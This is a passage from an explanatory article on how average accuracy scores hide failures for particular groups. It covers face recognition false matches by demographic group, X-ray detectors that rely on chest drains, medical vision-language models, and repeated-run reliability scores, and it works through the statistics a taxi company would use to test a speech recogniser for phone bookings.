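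| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The rate for the older Nigerian women is over 200 times the rate for the young Polish men, although all the photos are high-quality portraits.

A false match rate of 1 in 200 may sound tolerable, but a search compares each face with everyone in a database. If the database has N people and F is the false match rate, the chance that a search raises a false alarm is

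1 − (1 − F)^N

which is close to N × F when that product is small. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the NIST scientist who runs these tests, gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats on file and 10,000 visitors a day. If F is one in a million, the casino gets about five false alarms a day. If F were 200 times higher for some visitors, about one in ten of them would set off an alarm.

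The differences between groups vary widely by algorithm. In NIST's test of database searches, one algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another raised them at most three times as often for any group as for Eastern European women. The database had 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, which accounts for a factor of about 3.4 in the 200-fold difference. NIST advises operators to set the threshold based on the group for which the system performs worst. This protects that group but causes more misses for everyone.

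These errors have harmed people. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, and found more false alarms in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026. But the arrests are poor evidence about group differences, because police searches often set no minimum similarity score. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates even if the right person is not in the database, and an officer has to reject them all.

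### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A lung can collapse when air gets between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a neural network that detects collapsed lungs. It was trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions but none for chest drains. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, then recorded which of the test patients with a collapsed lung had one.

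The study measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 |

The three figures were probably calculated with somewhat different comparison X-rays, since using the same ones would give an overall AUC of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large either way.

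A hospital would use a detector to find undiagnosed collapsed lungs, and almost none of those patients would have a drain, because a drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the collapse. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that treated cases are usually benign, whereas untreated ones are life-threatening. Patients without a drain make up a fifth of the positive test cases but nearly all of the cases in which an alert could help.

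The network had probably learned to look for the drain, which is easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) supports this. It examined why such detectors perform differently for men and women, and found that the difference was no longer significant when the numbers of men and women with drains were balanced. The gap between the sexes came largely from the uneven numbers of drains, just as the gaps between dialects in the speech studies came largely from something other than dialect.

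Hidden strata do not always cause such large failures. In the same 2019 paper, a network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% of the subtle ones. The second figure is uncertain because there were only 38 subtle fractures.

The researchers also tried to find the weak subgroup without a radiologist's labels, by having a program group X-rays that the network represented similarly. In the group with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The method did not separate the known subtypes well in a collection of bone X-rays. Somebody also still has to work out what the X-rays in a group have in common.

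### Medical chatbots and missed diagnoses

Newer systems answer written questions about an image. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked five freely downloadable models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from the same public collection. Each question was about one of seven findings, and the correct answer was "yes" for exactly half. They then repeated the test for collapsed lungs on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined each collapse.

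| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Collapsed lungs found, first collection | Collapsed lungs found, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 69.8% | 37.7% | 47.0% |
| Lingshu 7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 86.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 51.8% | 0% | 0% |

The fifth model answered "no" to nearly every question. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 collapsed lungs in either collection, yet described healthy lungs in fluent medical language.

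Those two models are a weaker example of a hidden failure than the paper suggests. Their overall accuracy already shows that they are almost useless, because always answering "no" would score 50%. MedGemma and Lingshu are a better example, because MedGemma had the higher overall accuracy but found far fewer collapsed lungs. Lingshu also answered "yes" more readily, giving false alarms on 25.0% of the healthy cases in the second collection, against 4.9% for MedGemma. Lingshu is still ahead, at 80.6% against 71.1%, when each model's accuracy on collapsed lungs is averaged with its accuracy on normal lungs.

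The models are small, and the results say little about the strongest commercial ones, which the researchers did not test.

### Skin images without skin labels

A test can show that a system performs poorly for a group only if the test data identify the group's members. Buolamwini and Gebru give the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. A 2017 study found such software as accurate as experts, but researchers can't calculate its accuracy for people with dark skin from a test set without skin colour labels. If images of dark skin were rare, missing every cancer in them would barely lower the overall score, as with the accented speech in VoxPopuli.

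NIST has a similar problem because it has no detailed records of ethnicity. It uses country of birth instead, and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents. This works reasonably well for Poland or Nigeria, but leaves out people born in countries with mixed populations, such as France or the United States.

According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard approach in medicine is to check software by recorded attributes such as age and sex. This approach cannot find weaknesses that come from features of the image itself, which clinical records don't describe.

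### The worst of several answers

A language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. An average over many answers hides this variation too, and a patient who asks once may get a bad answer.

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by physicians. It reports a worst-of-k score as well as an average. The researchers collect several answers to each question, take the lowest score among k of them, and average the result over all questions. Suppose a model has given n answers to one question, with scores s₁ to sₙ in order from lowest to highest. The expected lowest score among k of them, chosen at random, is

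W(k) = Σ s_i × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score s_i is the lowest of the k if it is chosen and the other k − 1 all come from the n − i answers ranked above it.

Take ten answers, of which eight score 0.9, one scores 0.5 and one scores 0.2.

| k | Expected worst score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 |

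At k = 1 the score is the ordinary average, and at k = 10 it is simply the worst answer.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case scores were a third lower than their averages. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used 60 medical cases with ten answers each. The score at k = 10 was about a third lower than the average for the medical model MedGPT and two thirds lower for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B, all of which are now old models.

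An inconsistent grader can lower the worst-of-k score even when the model is reliable. If identical answers get different scores, the lowest of ten will be below the average.

### Passing every time

For a task with a clear pass or fail, the equivalent score is the chance of passing all k attempts. If a model passes c of n recorded attempts, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k). *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes eight of ten attempts, which scores 2.2% for k = 8. This figure can mislead, because an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 0.8⁸ = 16.8% chance of passing eight attempts in a row. Ten attempts are too few for a good estimate, since nine passes would give 20% and ten would give 100%.

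*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on each of a set of auditing tasks. The last column shows the share of tasks that would be passed in all eight runs if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent.

| Model | One run | Both of 2 | All of 4 | All of 8 | All of 8, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 60% | 50% | 44% | 5% |
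| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 29% | 18% | 13% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 21% | 17% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 17% | 7% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 22% | 19% | 18% | under 0.1% |

The scores fall much more slowly than in the last column because each model consistently passes some tasks and consistently fails others. A recogniser's errors similarly cluster by speaker.

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same score on one run, but GLM-5.2 passes about a sixth of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi K3 does so on almost none. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks last of the eleven models on one run but ties for third on eight. The rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.6 across the models, so a model with a higher average is usually more reliable, with some large exceptions.

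The ranking also changes in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single run (58.3%) but second for passing all 20 (46.9%). Kimi K3 passed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time.

Measurements of reliability can themselves be unreliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes two rounds of repeated tests on a Claude Sonnet model with the same settings. The model's results varied between runs on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one round and on 46.0% of a 50-task subset in the other. A random subset of that size would be expected to contain about 13 such tasks, but this one had 23.

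### Where the comparison with speech breaks down

Someone who calls a taxi company every week with the same voice and address is in effect repeating a task. If the recogniser is consistent, the caller always gets the right car or always gets the wrong one, and a repeated-run test would not detect a recogniser that is always wrong. For speech, differences between callers probably matter more than differences between runs, although Whisper sometimes transcribes the same recording differently on different runs.

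Speech also has a mostly agreed right answer, since a caller knows which street they named, but health advice has no such answer to check scores against. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental health conversations from HealthBench, uses a panel of three language models as graders. GPT-5.5 scored 0.62 on all 610 conversations and 0.40 on the 119 hard ones, though the gap partly reflects how the hard ones were chosen.

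A lung in an X-ray is either collapsed or not, but the labels in the public collection come from doctors' written reports, and some are wrong. So Kale and Bajwa repeated their test on images that radiologists had marked up.

Some subgroups are easier to find in speech than in medicine. A program can sort recordings by length, or pick out those with a number or street name in the reference transcript, without new labels like those from the radiologist who looked for drains. Accent and first language are harder to identify, as skin colour is in face analysis, because someone has to ask the speakers or judge from the recordings.

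In face recognition, unlike speech recognition, a person's risk of a false match depends on who else is in the database, so the same algorithm can be safe for a group in one city and unsafe in another.

### Whether the weak groups have caught up

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that overall accuracy on large, varied test sets has risen, and that it has also risen for groups that systems recognize poorly. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues similarly that modern face recognition systems are highly accurate overall, that the worst algorithms in NIST's tests rarely end up in products, and that poor images have caused most errors. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but much of this is true.

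Grother shows that face recognition has improved greatly. Two leading algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. One company's rate of such misses kept falling from 2017 to 2026. Because older and weaker algorithms miss more people, miss rates have probably also fallen for the groups with the most misses.

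But NIST measures those gains at a fixed false match rate. A better algorithm misses fewer matches at that rate, but its false matches need not be more evenly spread between groups. Grother uses CloudWalk's December 2020 algorithm to examine whether the most accurate algorithm is unbiased. At a nominal false match rate of 1 in 33,000, its rate for the worst group was about 1 in 150. Poor images cannot explain that, since these were good portraits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to similar faces and says that too few training images of a group can make them more common.

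In 2019, NIST found that face recognition algorithms produced more false matches among women, East Asians, Africans, and the oldest and youngest people. Its December 2025 summary describes nearly the same pattern, with exceptions, and reports that some developers have since reduced the differences. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the right training data can reduce errors for a group. Similarly, speech recognisers improved on children's speech after training on children's voices.

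The evidence from medicine on whether larger models do better is mixed. Kale and Bajwa tested larger versions of two of the models in their study. MedGemma detected 56.5% of the collapsed lungs with 27 billion parameters, up from 37.7% with 4 billion. Qwen2.5-VL's overall accuracy was 56.0% with 72 billion parameters, up from 51.8% with 7 billion, but the larger version still missed 413 of the 432 collapsed lungs.

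## Testing a system for a particular use

A company can measure its own error rate, which it cannot get from a leaderboard. Suppose a taxi company's phone line gets 2,000 calls a day. Software asks callers where they want to be picked up, transcribes the answer, looks it up on a map and sends a car. The company has narrowed its choice to two recognisers and wants to know whether either is good enough and which checks to build around it. The company and all its figures are invented to show the method.

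### What callers say, and what a mistake costs

The staff start by listing the kinds of request and the typical cost of getting each one wrong.

| Request | Example | Share of calls | Time lost per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number and street | "1450 Geary" | 50% | 8 minutes |
| Street name only | "I'm on Sloat" | 20% | 12 minutes |
| Landmark or business | "Outside the General Hospital" | 20% | 12 minutes |
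| Cancellation | "Cancel my cab" | 10% | 20 minutes |

A wrong house number usually does less harm than a wrong street, because the car often still reaches the right street. A missed cancellation sends a driver to a pickup with no passenger. Averages also obscure the worst cases here, because missing dialysis harms a patient far more than an eight-minute delay. The company can treat calls about medical trips as a separate stratum. "Yes" and "no" also belong on the list, since a system that hears "no" as "yes" will confirm a wrong address.

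To estimate the shares, staff listen to 400 calls drawn at random from two ordinary weeks. With 400 calls, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

An operator needs a random sample of calls to estimate how often its system will fail, because a sample of calls that went wrong would exaggerate the error rate. Wei and Zhao (2026), in *KeyASRBench*, built a ten-hour test from Chinese and English recordings, aiming to take 55% of it from clips that at least two of three chosen recognisers had transcribed badly. Seven systems had error rates of 13.6 to 33.8% on names and technical terms in this set, compared with 10.7 to 27.3% on another half hour chosen without looking at any recogniser's output. Hard clips are still useful for finding faults.

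The company should also sample callers, since a few regulars may make a large share of the calls. Call recordings don't come with the caller's age or first language, so the company has to ask some of its customers for this information. Census figures are a poor substitute because a city's taxi callers differ from its residents as a whole. Zhou and colleagues point out that taxis matter especially to elderly, low-income and disabled people.

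### Real calls or staged ones

Recordings of real calls have the right voices, phones and background noise, but a recording of a caller giving their home address identifies them. The company needs callers' consent to keep and use the recordings, and callers who agree may differ from those who refuse. Even with podcasts and panel discussions, Wei and Zhao keep the audio and transcripts under controlled access and withhold the names of speakers and programmes.

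Real calls also lack labels, because nobody has written down where each caller was. The company can get most of these labels by running the recogniser silently for a month while human dispatchers keep taking the calls. The software logs where it would have sent each car, and staff compare that with the dispatcher's booking and the place where the passenger got in. The main weakness of this test is that callers may speak differently to a machine than to a dispatcher who can ask questions.

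In staged calls, the company pays people to request a car from a given address, so it knows the correct address and can recruit speakers of particular languages. The calls are more realistic if people work from a marked map and phone from a street on their own mobiles than if they read a written address from a screen at home.

The phone and the way people hold it matter more for some systems than for others. When Tay and colleagues simulated a speaker several metres from the microphone, the error rate on read English rose from 6.0% to 71.0% for Deepgram's Nova 2, but only from 3.6% to 6.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Encoding the audio for older mobile networks raised the average error rate from 19.5% to 47.6% on conversational Korean, but only from 19.9% to 22.9% on conversational English. Callers on speakerphone are much closer to the microphone than several metres, but the company should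 still include some speakerphone calls in its test.

### What synthetic speech is worth

Synthetic voices could read out every street name in the city cheaply. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a test estimates error rates on real speech. They took 507 recordings of people reading Turkish sentences, had several speech generators read the same sentences, and ran both versions through six recognisers. They defined the synthetic set's worth as the number of real recordings, drawn at random, that would estimate a recogniser's true error rate as closely as the synthetic set did.

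| Test set | Worth in real recordings |
|---|---|
| XTTS, stock voices | 9 |
| XTTS, clones of the real speakers | 32 |
| XTTS, stock voices with the sound of the real recordings added | 45 |
| Chatterbox, clones with the sound of the real recordings added | 122 |
| VoxCPM2, clones of the real speakers | 3 |
| The 507 real recordings | 251 |

The "sound of the real recordings" means each original's background noise, loudness and frequency balance. The real recordings are worth only 251 because the researchers picked those with a good match for voice cloning, which made them slightly unrepresentative. The 122 has a plausible range of 49 to 239, and it fell to 70 when the researchers used 19 recognisers.

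Of the synthetic sets, VoxCPM2's clones best reproduced which sentences are hard, but the error rate on them was 10.2 points lower than on the real recordings. A company that used them to estimate its error rate would get a figure that is far too low.

Tests on synthetic speech usually understate errors, but not always. XTTS's stock voices were easier for the recognisers than real speech by 5.7 points, while Chatterbox's were harder by 4.5 points on a second Turkish collection. Such tests understate errors most when the recogniser was trained on synthetic voices. Goodarzi and colleagues trained one on cloned children's voices, and its error rate was 2.1% on synthetic test clips and 16.4% on real children. So if the taxi company fine-tunes a recogniser on synthetic street names, it has to test the result on real people.

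Synthetic voices are best used here to screen the full list of streets for names the system gets wrong. People can then record the names that fail. Some of these names will not fail with human speech, since earlier work that Tuncer and colleagues cite found that 21 to 34% of the failures on synthetic speech did not occur with human speech. A name that passes may still fail with real callers, so the main test also needs its random sample of streets.

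### Keeping the test recordings fresh

The company's own recordings have an advantage over any public test set because no developer has seen them. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that a model on the Open ASR Leaderboard was trained on the leaderboard's public test sets, and audits of VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech found that several models had adapted to those sets. The taxi company should forbid its suppliers to train on the test calls, or record new calls after a supplier has released its model.

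The company's engineers can also spoil the test. If they adjust the list of street names until the system does well on certain recordings, they need other recordings for the final test. These should come from other callers, because a system tuned on one person's voice is likely to do better on that person's other calls than on a new caller's.

### Scoring by the place, not the text

A passenger cares whether the car comes to the right place, so the taxi company scores the place its dispatch software finds for each transcript. Zhou and colleagues did something similar with Google Maps, but left out the clips with no match. The company should count these separately from wrong matches, because the software asks the passenger again when it finds no match, but sends a car to the wrong place when it finds a wrong one.

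Map software makes its own mistakes, even when the text is correct. *MESSY STREETS* (2026) tests twelve address-lookup services on addresses copied word for word from web pages. The main problem was that services failed to return the address at all. In a check of twenty addresses that the free service Nominatim could not match, it could find every one after a change to the wording, such as dropping a suite number.

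Mistakes are more dangerous when the system gives no sign of them. *Wrong yet Confident* (2026) describes ten cases in which the commercial service HERE replaced a home address with a business, landmark or public building up to 107 km away and gave the result its highest precision rating. All three services in the study failed on 1.4% of urban addresses and 18.4% of rural ones.

Staff look up both the correct address and the recogniser's transcript to separate the two kinds of fault. If the correct address leads to the wrong place, the map software is at fault and changing recognisers won't help. If only the transcript leads to the wrong place, the recogniser is at fault. Both kinds count in the final figure because the passenger is stranded either way.

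### How many calls a rare failure needs

Suppose the company wants to be confident that fewer than 1% of calls end with a car at the wrong place. If the true rate is p and calls are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n calls is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The company wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a system with a failure rate of p would rarely get through by luck. Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

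because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For p = 1%, n is 299. So if 300 independent calls produce no wrong car, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 calls.

Ten calls from one person are not independent, as Herron and colleagues stress. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, the factor by which the number of calls has to grow. If each caller makes m calls and the outcomes of two calls by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

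design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten calls per caller and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the company needs 300 × 2.8 = 840 calls, from 84 callers.

| Calls per person | Design effect | Calls needed | Callers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 540 | 108 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 840 | 84 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 2,040 | 68 |

Increasing the calls per person from ten to thirty reduces the number of callers needed by only 16 and adds 1,200 calls. The company needs at least 60 callers, however many calls each person makes. By the same arithmetic, the 2,262 San Francisco clips provide about as much information as 340 independent clips, because each of the 78 people recorded 29.

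The design effect is a rule of thumb, and for failures this rare it sometimes overstates the sample needed. For example, a correlation of 0.2 could arise because about 5% of callers have trouble on a fifth of their calls and the rest never do. In that case, 68 callers making ten calls each would be enough.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that sends a car to the wrong place on one call in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 calls without a failure. Allowing a few failures gives good systems a better chance of passing, but the test then needs more calls.

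| Failures allowed | Independent calls needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

With ten calls per person, each number of calls has to be multiplied by 2.8. A company with money for only 840 calls should therefore expect to reject some systems that are good enough.

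### Resampling by speaker

When a test does produce failures, the company needs a range for the true error rate as well as a single estimate. A common way to get the range is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the test results and measures how much the error rate varies between them. The usual version draws individual clips, which treats them as independent. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, draw whole blocks of related clips instead. For the taxi line, a block is everything one caller said.

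1. Draw 84 callers at random from the 84 in the test, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the calls of every caller drawn, and calculate the error rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 error rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

To compare its two recognisers, the company calculates the difference between their error rates on each draw, using the same callers for both.

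Liu and Peng tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true difference between two systems. With 30 clips per block and a correlation of 0.2, the 95% intervals from the usual bootstrap contained the true difference only 54% of the time, while those from resampling whole blocks contained it 95% of the time. The whole-block intervals were 2.57 times as wide, close to the predicted 2.61, which is the square root of the design effect (6.8).

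On real meeting recordings, the standard error of the difference between two Facebook recognisers was 0.067 points with the usual method and 0.153 with blocks. This implies a correlation of about 0.02 within a block of roughly 190 clips, far below 0.2. But this correlation is for the difference between two related systems. A speaker who is hard for one is probably hard for the other, so much of the speaker's effect cancels out. The company should estimate the correlation from its own small pilot and not rely on 0.2.

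To use the method, the tester needs to know which calls are related. For a taxi line, phone numbers usually show this, although families may share a phone. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a way to infer the groups of related utterances when there is no such record, and then resample those groups.

Resampling is useless if the test has no failures, because every new sample will also have none and the interval will run from 0% to 0%. The 3/n rule, adjusted for the design effect, can be used in that case.

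### Setting the rule before the test

The company should decide what counts as good enough before it sees any results. Otherwise a manager who likes one supplier can argue that 1.4% is close enough to 1%. Tuncer and colleagues fixed their pass marks before computing anything, and most of their synthetic sets then failed the mark for reproducing which sentences are hard. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) also defines its scoring rules before anyone reviews the outputs, and it reports a profile of separate results instead of a single score.

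The taxi company writes down three conditions.

- The whole system sends a car to the wrong place on fewer than 1% of calls, with 95% confidence.
- For every kind of request and every speaker group, it does so on fewer than 3%.
- It passes at most 15% of calls to a person.

A system has to meet all three requirements. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026), a test of voice agents, applies the same kind of rule to single conversations, because an average can hide a serious failure on one measure. If the taxi company's system fails for only one kind of request, the company can send those requests to its dispatchers and automate the others.

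Showing a failure rate below 3% takes 99 independent calls without a failure, or 28 callers making ten calls each. The first condition therefore requires 84 callers, 28 from each of three speaker groups.

Testing several suppliers' systems makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If the true failure rate of each system is exactly 1%, each has a 5% chance of passing the first condition by luck. The chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10% with two such systems and 25% with five. The company can test the winner again on new callers, or require stronger evidence from each system at the start.

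### Reading the results

Each of the 84 callers makes ten requests of each kind. The table shows how often the better recogniser's first transcript would have sent a car to the wrong place, before any checks.

| Request | All callers | Worst speaker group | One caller in ten has at least | Minutes lost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House number and street | 12% | 22% | 30% | 480 |
| Street name only | 25% | 41% | 60% | 600 |
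| Landmark or business | 9% | 15% | 20% | 216 |
| Cancellation | 3% | 5% | 10% | 60 |

The overall rate, weighted by share of calls, is 13.1%. Street names on their own make up a fifth of the calls but 44% of the lost time, so they are the first thing to fix.

The fourth column is imprecise because ten requests give only a rough estimate of one caller's error rate. If every caller had a true error rate of 12%, about one in nine would still have three or more errors in ten by chance, so the 30% in the first row is no evidence that some callers fare worse than others. The 60% in the second row does show that street names are much harder for some callers, since only 2% of callers with a true rate of 25% would have six or more errors in ten.

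The worst group's measured error rate is also probably a little too high, because it is the highest of several uncertain estimates. Testing more callers from that group would give a more accurate figure.

The company also wants to know how much street noise the system can handle. Tay and colleagues suggest tracking the 90th percentile of the error rate, which the worst tenth of clips exceed, as the recordings get worse. When they tested Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio on recordings with increasing amounts of echo, the average error rate rose gradually while the 90th percentile rose faster. They propose that a system should decline to answer beyond the point where the 90th percentile starts to climb steeply, which they call the elbow.

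The software gets each request to the taxi line either right or wrong, so a percentile over single clips would be either 0% or 100%. The company can instead calculate each caller's error rate and take a percentile over callers. If traffic noise raises the average error rate from 13% to 17% but the 90th-percentile caller's from 30% to 50%, the software should start passing calls to a person at that noise level. Mixing noise into quiet recordings only approximates real calls, because people raise their voices beside a busy road.

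### Read-backs, address lists and transfers to a person

A recogniser with a first-attempt error rate of 13% cannot meet the 1% condition alone, so the result depends on the checks around it. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on these checks. Ray and Barres work at Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, and at Mercor. They tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 200 short calls, most of which required the agent to obtain one value, such as a name, date or address, and store it exactly. The simulated callers were unusually helpful. They spelled words accurately when asked and corrected any mistake the agent read back.

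Each agent attempted every task in a normal call, a noisy call and a call with interruptions. When agents decided for themselves when to check a value, they got the value right in all three calls on 14 to 41% of tasks. Instructions that prescribed spelling, reading back, correcting and confirming raised this to 37 to 54% and made each call 21 to 28 seconds longer. An agent working in text passed all 200 tasks, so the difficulty came from the speech.

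Addresses were among the hardest values. Without prescribed checks, the agents got them right in all three conditions only 10% of the time, compared with 60% for dates. The addresses were invented, so the agents had no list of valid ones. A taxi company has such a list and should do better.

The agents often noticed a possible error but failed to fix it. Only 24 to 37% of the wrong values they checked ended up right. The recovery rate was 10% with no checks, 26% with a read-back alone, 24% with spelling alone and 35% with both. Agents chose when to check, so some of the difference may come from the kind of error rather than the check. Ray and Barres report that the agents often insisted on the wrong value or made up a new one. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar case in which a user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system wrote "Zoe". In another of its examples, repeated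 questions cut the word error rate (WER) on one passage from 41.0% to 2.4%.

These recovery rates are far below what independent second attempts would achieve, which for Whisper large on San Francisco's street names is 73%.

Checking only the doubtful answers would save callers time, but systems are bad at detecting their own errors. OpenAI's and Google's agents checked about two thirds of their wrong values and half of their right ones. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a detector for words that a system got wrong but would have got right from a cleaner recording, and tests it on meetings and dinner parties recorded from across the room. When 70% of the words it flagged were such errors, the detector found between 10% and 49% of the errors, depending on the collection. Asking speakers to repeat only the flagged words cut the WER by up to 24% in relative terms.

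That method requires the speaker to repeat the words in better conditions, which a caller beside a road may be unable to do. Parashar and colleagues also note that repetition cannot fix confusion between words that sound the same. The taxi company should read every address back to the caller, because its detector would miss many errors.

An agent gets more calls right when software checks each value against a database than when it relies on its own judgement. Ray and Barres tested this on calls that required two or three values. Validating each value and retrying after an error, instead of submitting everything at the end, raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. The taxi line can check street names against its address list in the same way. If a caller says "Sloat", this catches a transcript of "Slope", which isn't on the list, but misses "Sloan", which is.

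If the company also gives the list to the recogniser, the list should be short. *Lightweight Prompt Biasing for Contextualized End-to-End ASR Systems* (2025) reports that errors on names increased as the list grew, and that filtering the list first helped. The taxi company could put a caller's past pick-up addresses at the top and add only streets near them.

The last step is the transfer to a person. Little published evidence shows how many speech recognition errors this catches, so the company will have to measure it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, but the customers typed their messages.

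Suppose the system reads every address back and sends no car until the caller says yes. Suppose also that when callers reject a wrong address, a second attempt fixes 35% of these errors, the best recovery rate in Ray and Barres's comparison, and the system passes the rest to a dispatcher. The outcome then depends mostly on how often callers notice a wrong address.

| Callers who notice a wrong address | Cars sent to the wrong place | Fixed by the system | Passed to a person |
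|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 80% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 8.1% |

The system meets the 1% condition only if callers notice at least 92% of wrong addresses. For street names in the worst speaker group, where the first transcript is wrong 41% of the time, 2% of cars would go to the wrong place even if callers noticed 95% of the errors. That is within the 3% limit, but a test of 28 callers is probably too small to confirm it. The company might therefore send callers who give only a street name to a dispatcher, or have the software ask them for a house number or a cross street.

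The company can measure how often callers notice mistakes by making some on purpose. In some staged calls, the software reads back a wrong but similar address, such as "Sloan" for "Sloat", and staff count how many callers object. About 200 such calls, each from a different person, would be enough to estimate a rate near 95% to within 3 points. Paid participants may listen more carefully than a tired passenger, so the measured rate is probably a little high.

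Reading the address back also takes callers' time, about 25 seconds a call or 417 minutes per 1,000 calls. Without checks, wrong addresses would take up about 1,356 minutes, and the checks would save roughly four fifths of that if 80% of callers noticed the errors. The read-back is therefore worth having even without counting missed appointments.

Simulated callers let a company test the whole system many times at low cost. *τ-Voice* (2026) compares agents on customer service tasks. The best voice agent completed 51% of them with clean audio and 38% with noise, varied accents and natural interruptions, compared with 85% for a model working in text. Bogavelli and colleagues ran repeated simulated calls with twelve systems, and none passed for both accuracy and caller experience on more than half of the calls. But in a check of four systems, they had to rerun 12% of the calls, almost always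 because the simulated caller had drifted from its instructions. A taxi company that doesn't check its simulated callers will blame its system for their mistakes, or miss failures that a more realistic caller would have caused. The final test should use real people on real phones.

### Unexpected callers and later changes

Testing by stratum covers only the strata that someone listed. The taxi company may not have thought of callers who use an electronic voice aid, or people who phone from a bar while a friend shouts the address. Nobody realised that chest drains mattered until a radiologist looked at X-rays of collapsed lungs.

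Random sampling gives some protection because it can include a kind of caller nobody has identified. If 1% of callers belong to such a group, a random sample of 300 callers has a 95% chance of including at least one member, while a sample of 84 has a 57% chance. One caller is too few to measure the group's error rate, but someone listening to the failed calls might recognise the problem and add the group to the next test.

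The results also go out of date. Suppliers can change a model without changing its name, so Wei and Zhao identify the two commercial services in their test by the dates they ran them. The company can run the same set of recordings through the service every month. If the transcripts change, the supplier has probably changed something, and the company should repeat the full test. This check cannot detect changes outside the service, such as a new housing estate whose street names are not in the recordings.

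Live calls reveal some of these changes, and the company can ask drivers to report every wrong address. But customers whose addresses the system keeps getting wrong will hang up or switch to another taxi company, and their calls will disappear from the figures. The error rate on live calls can then fall even though the system has not improved. The company therefore also has to count the callers who give up and find out why they left.
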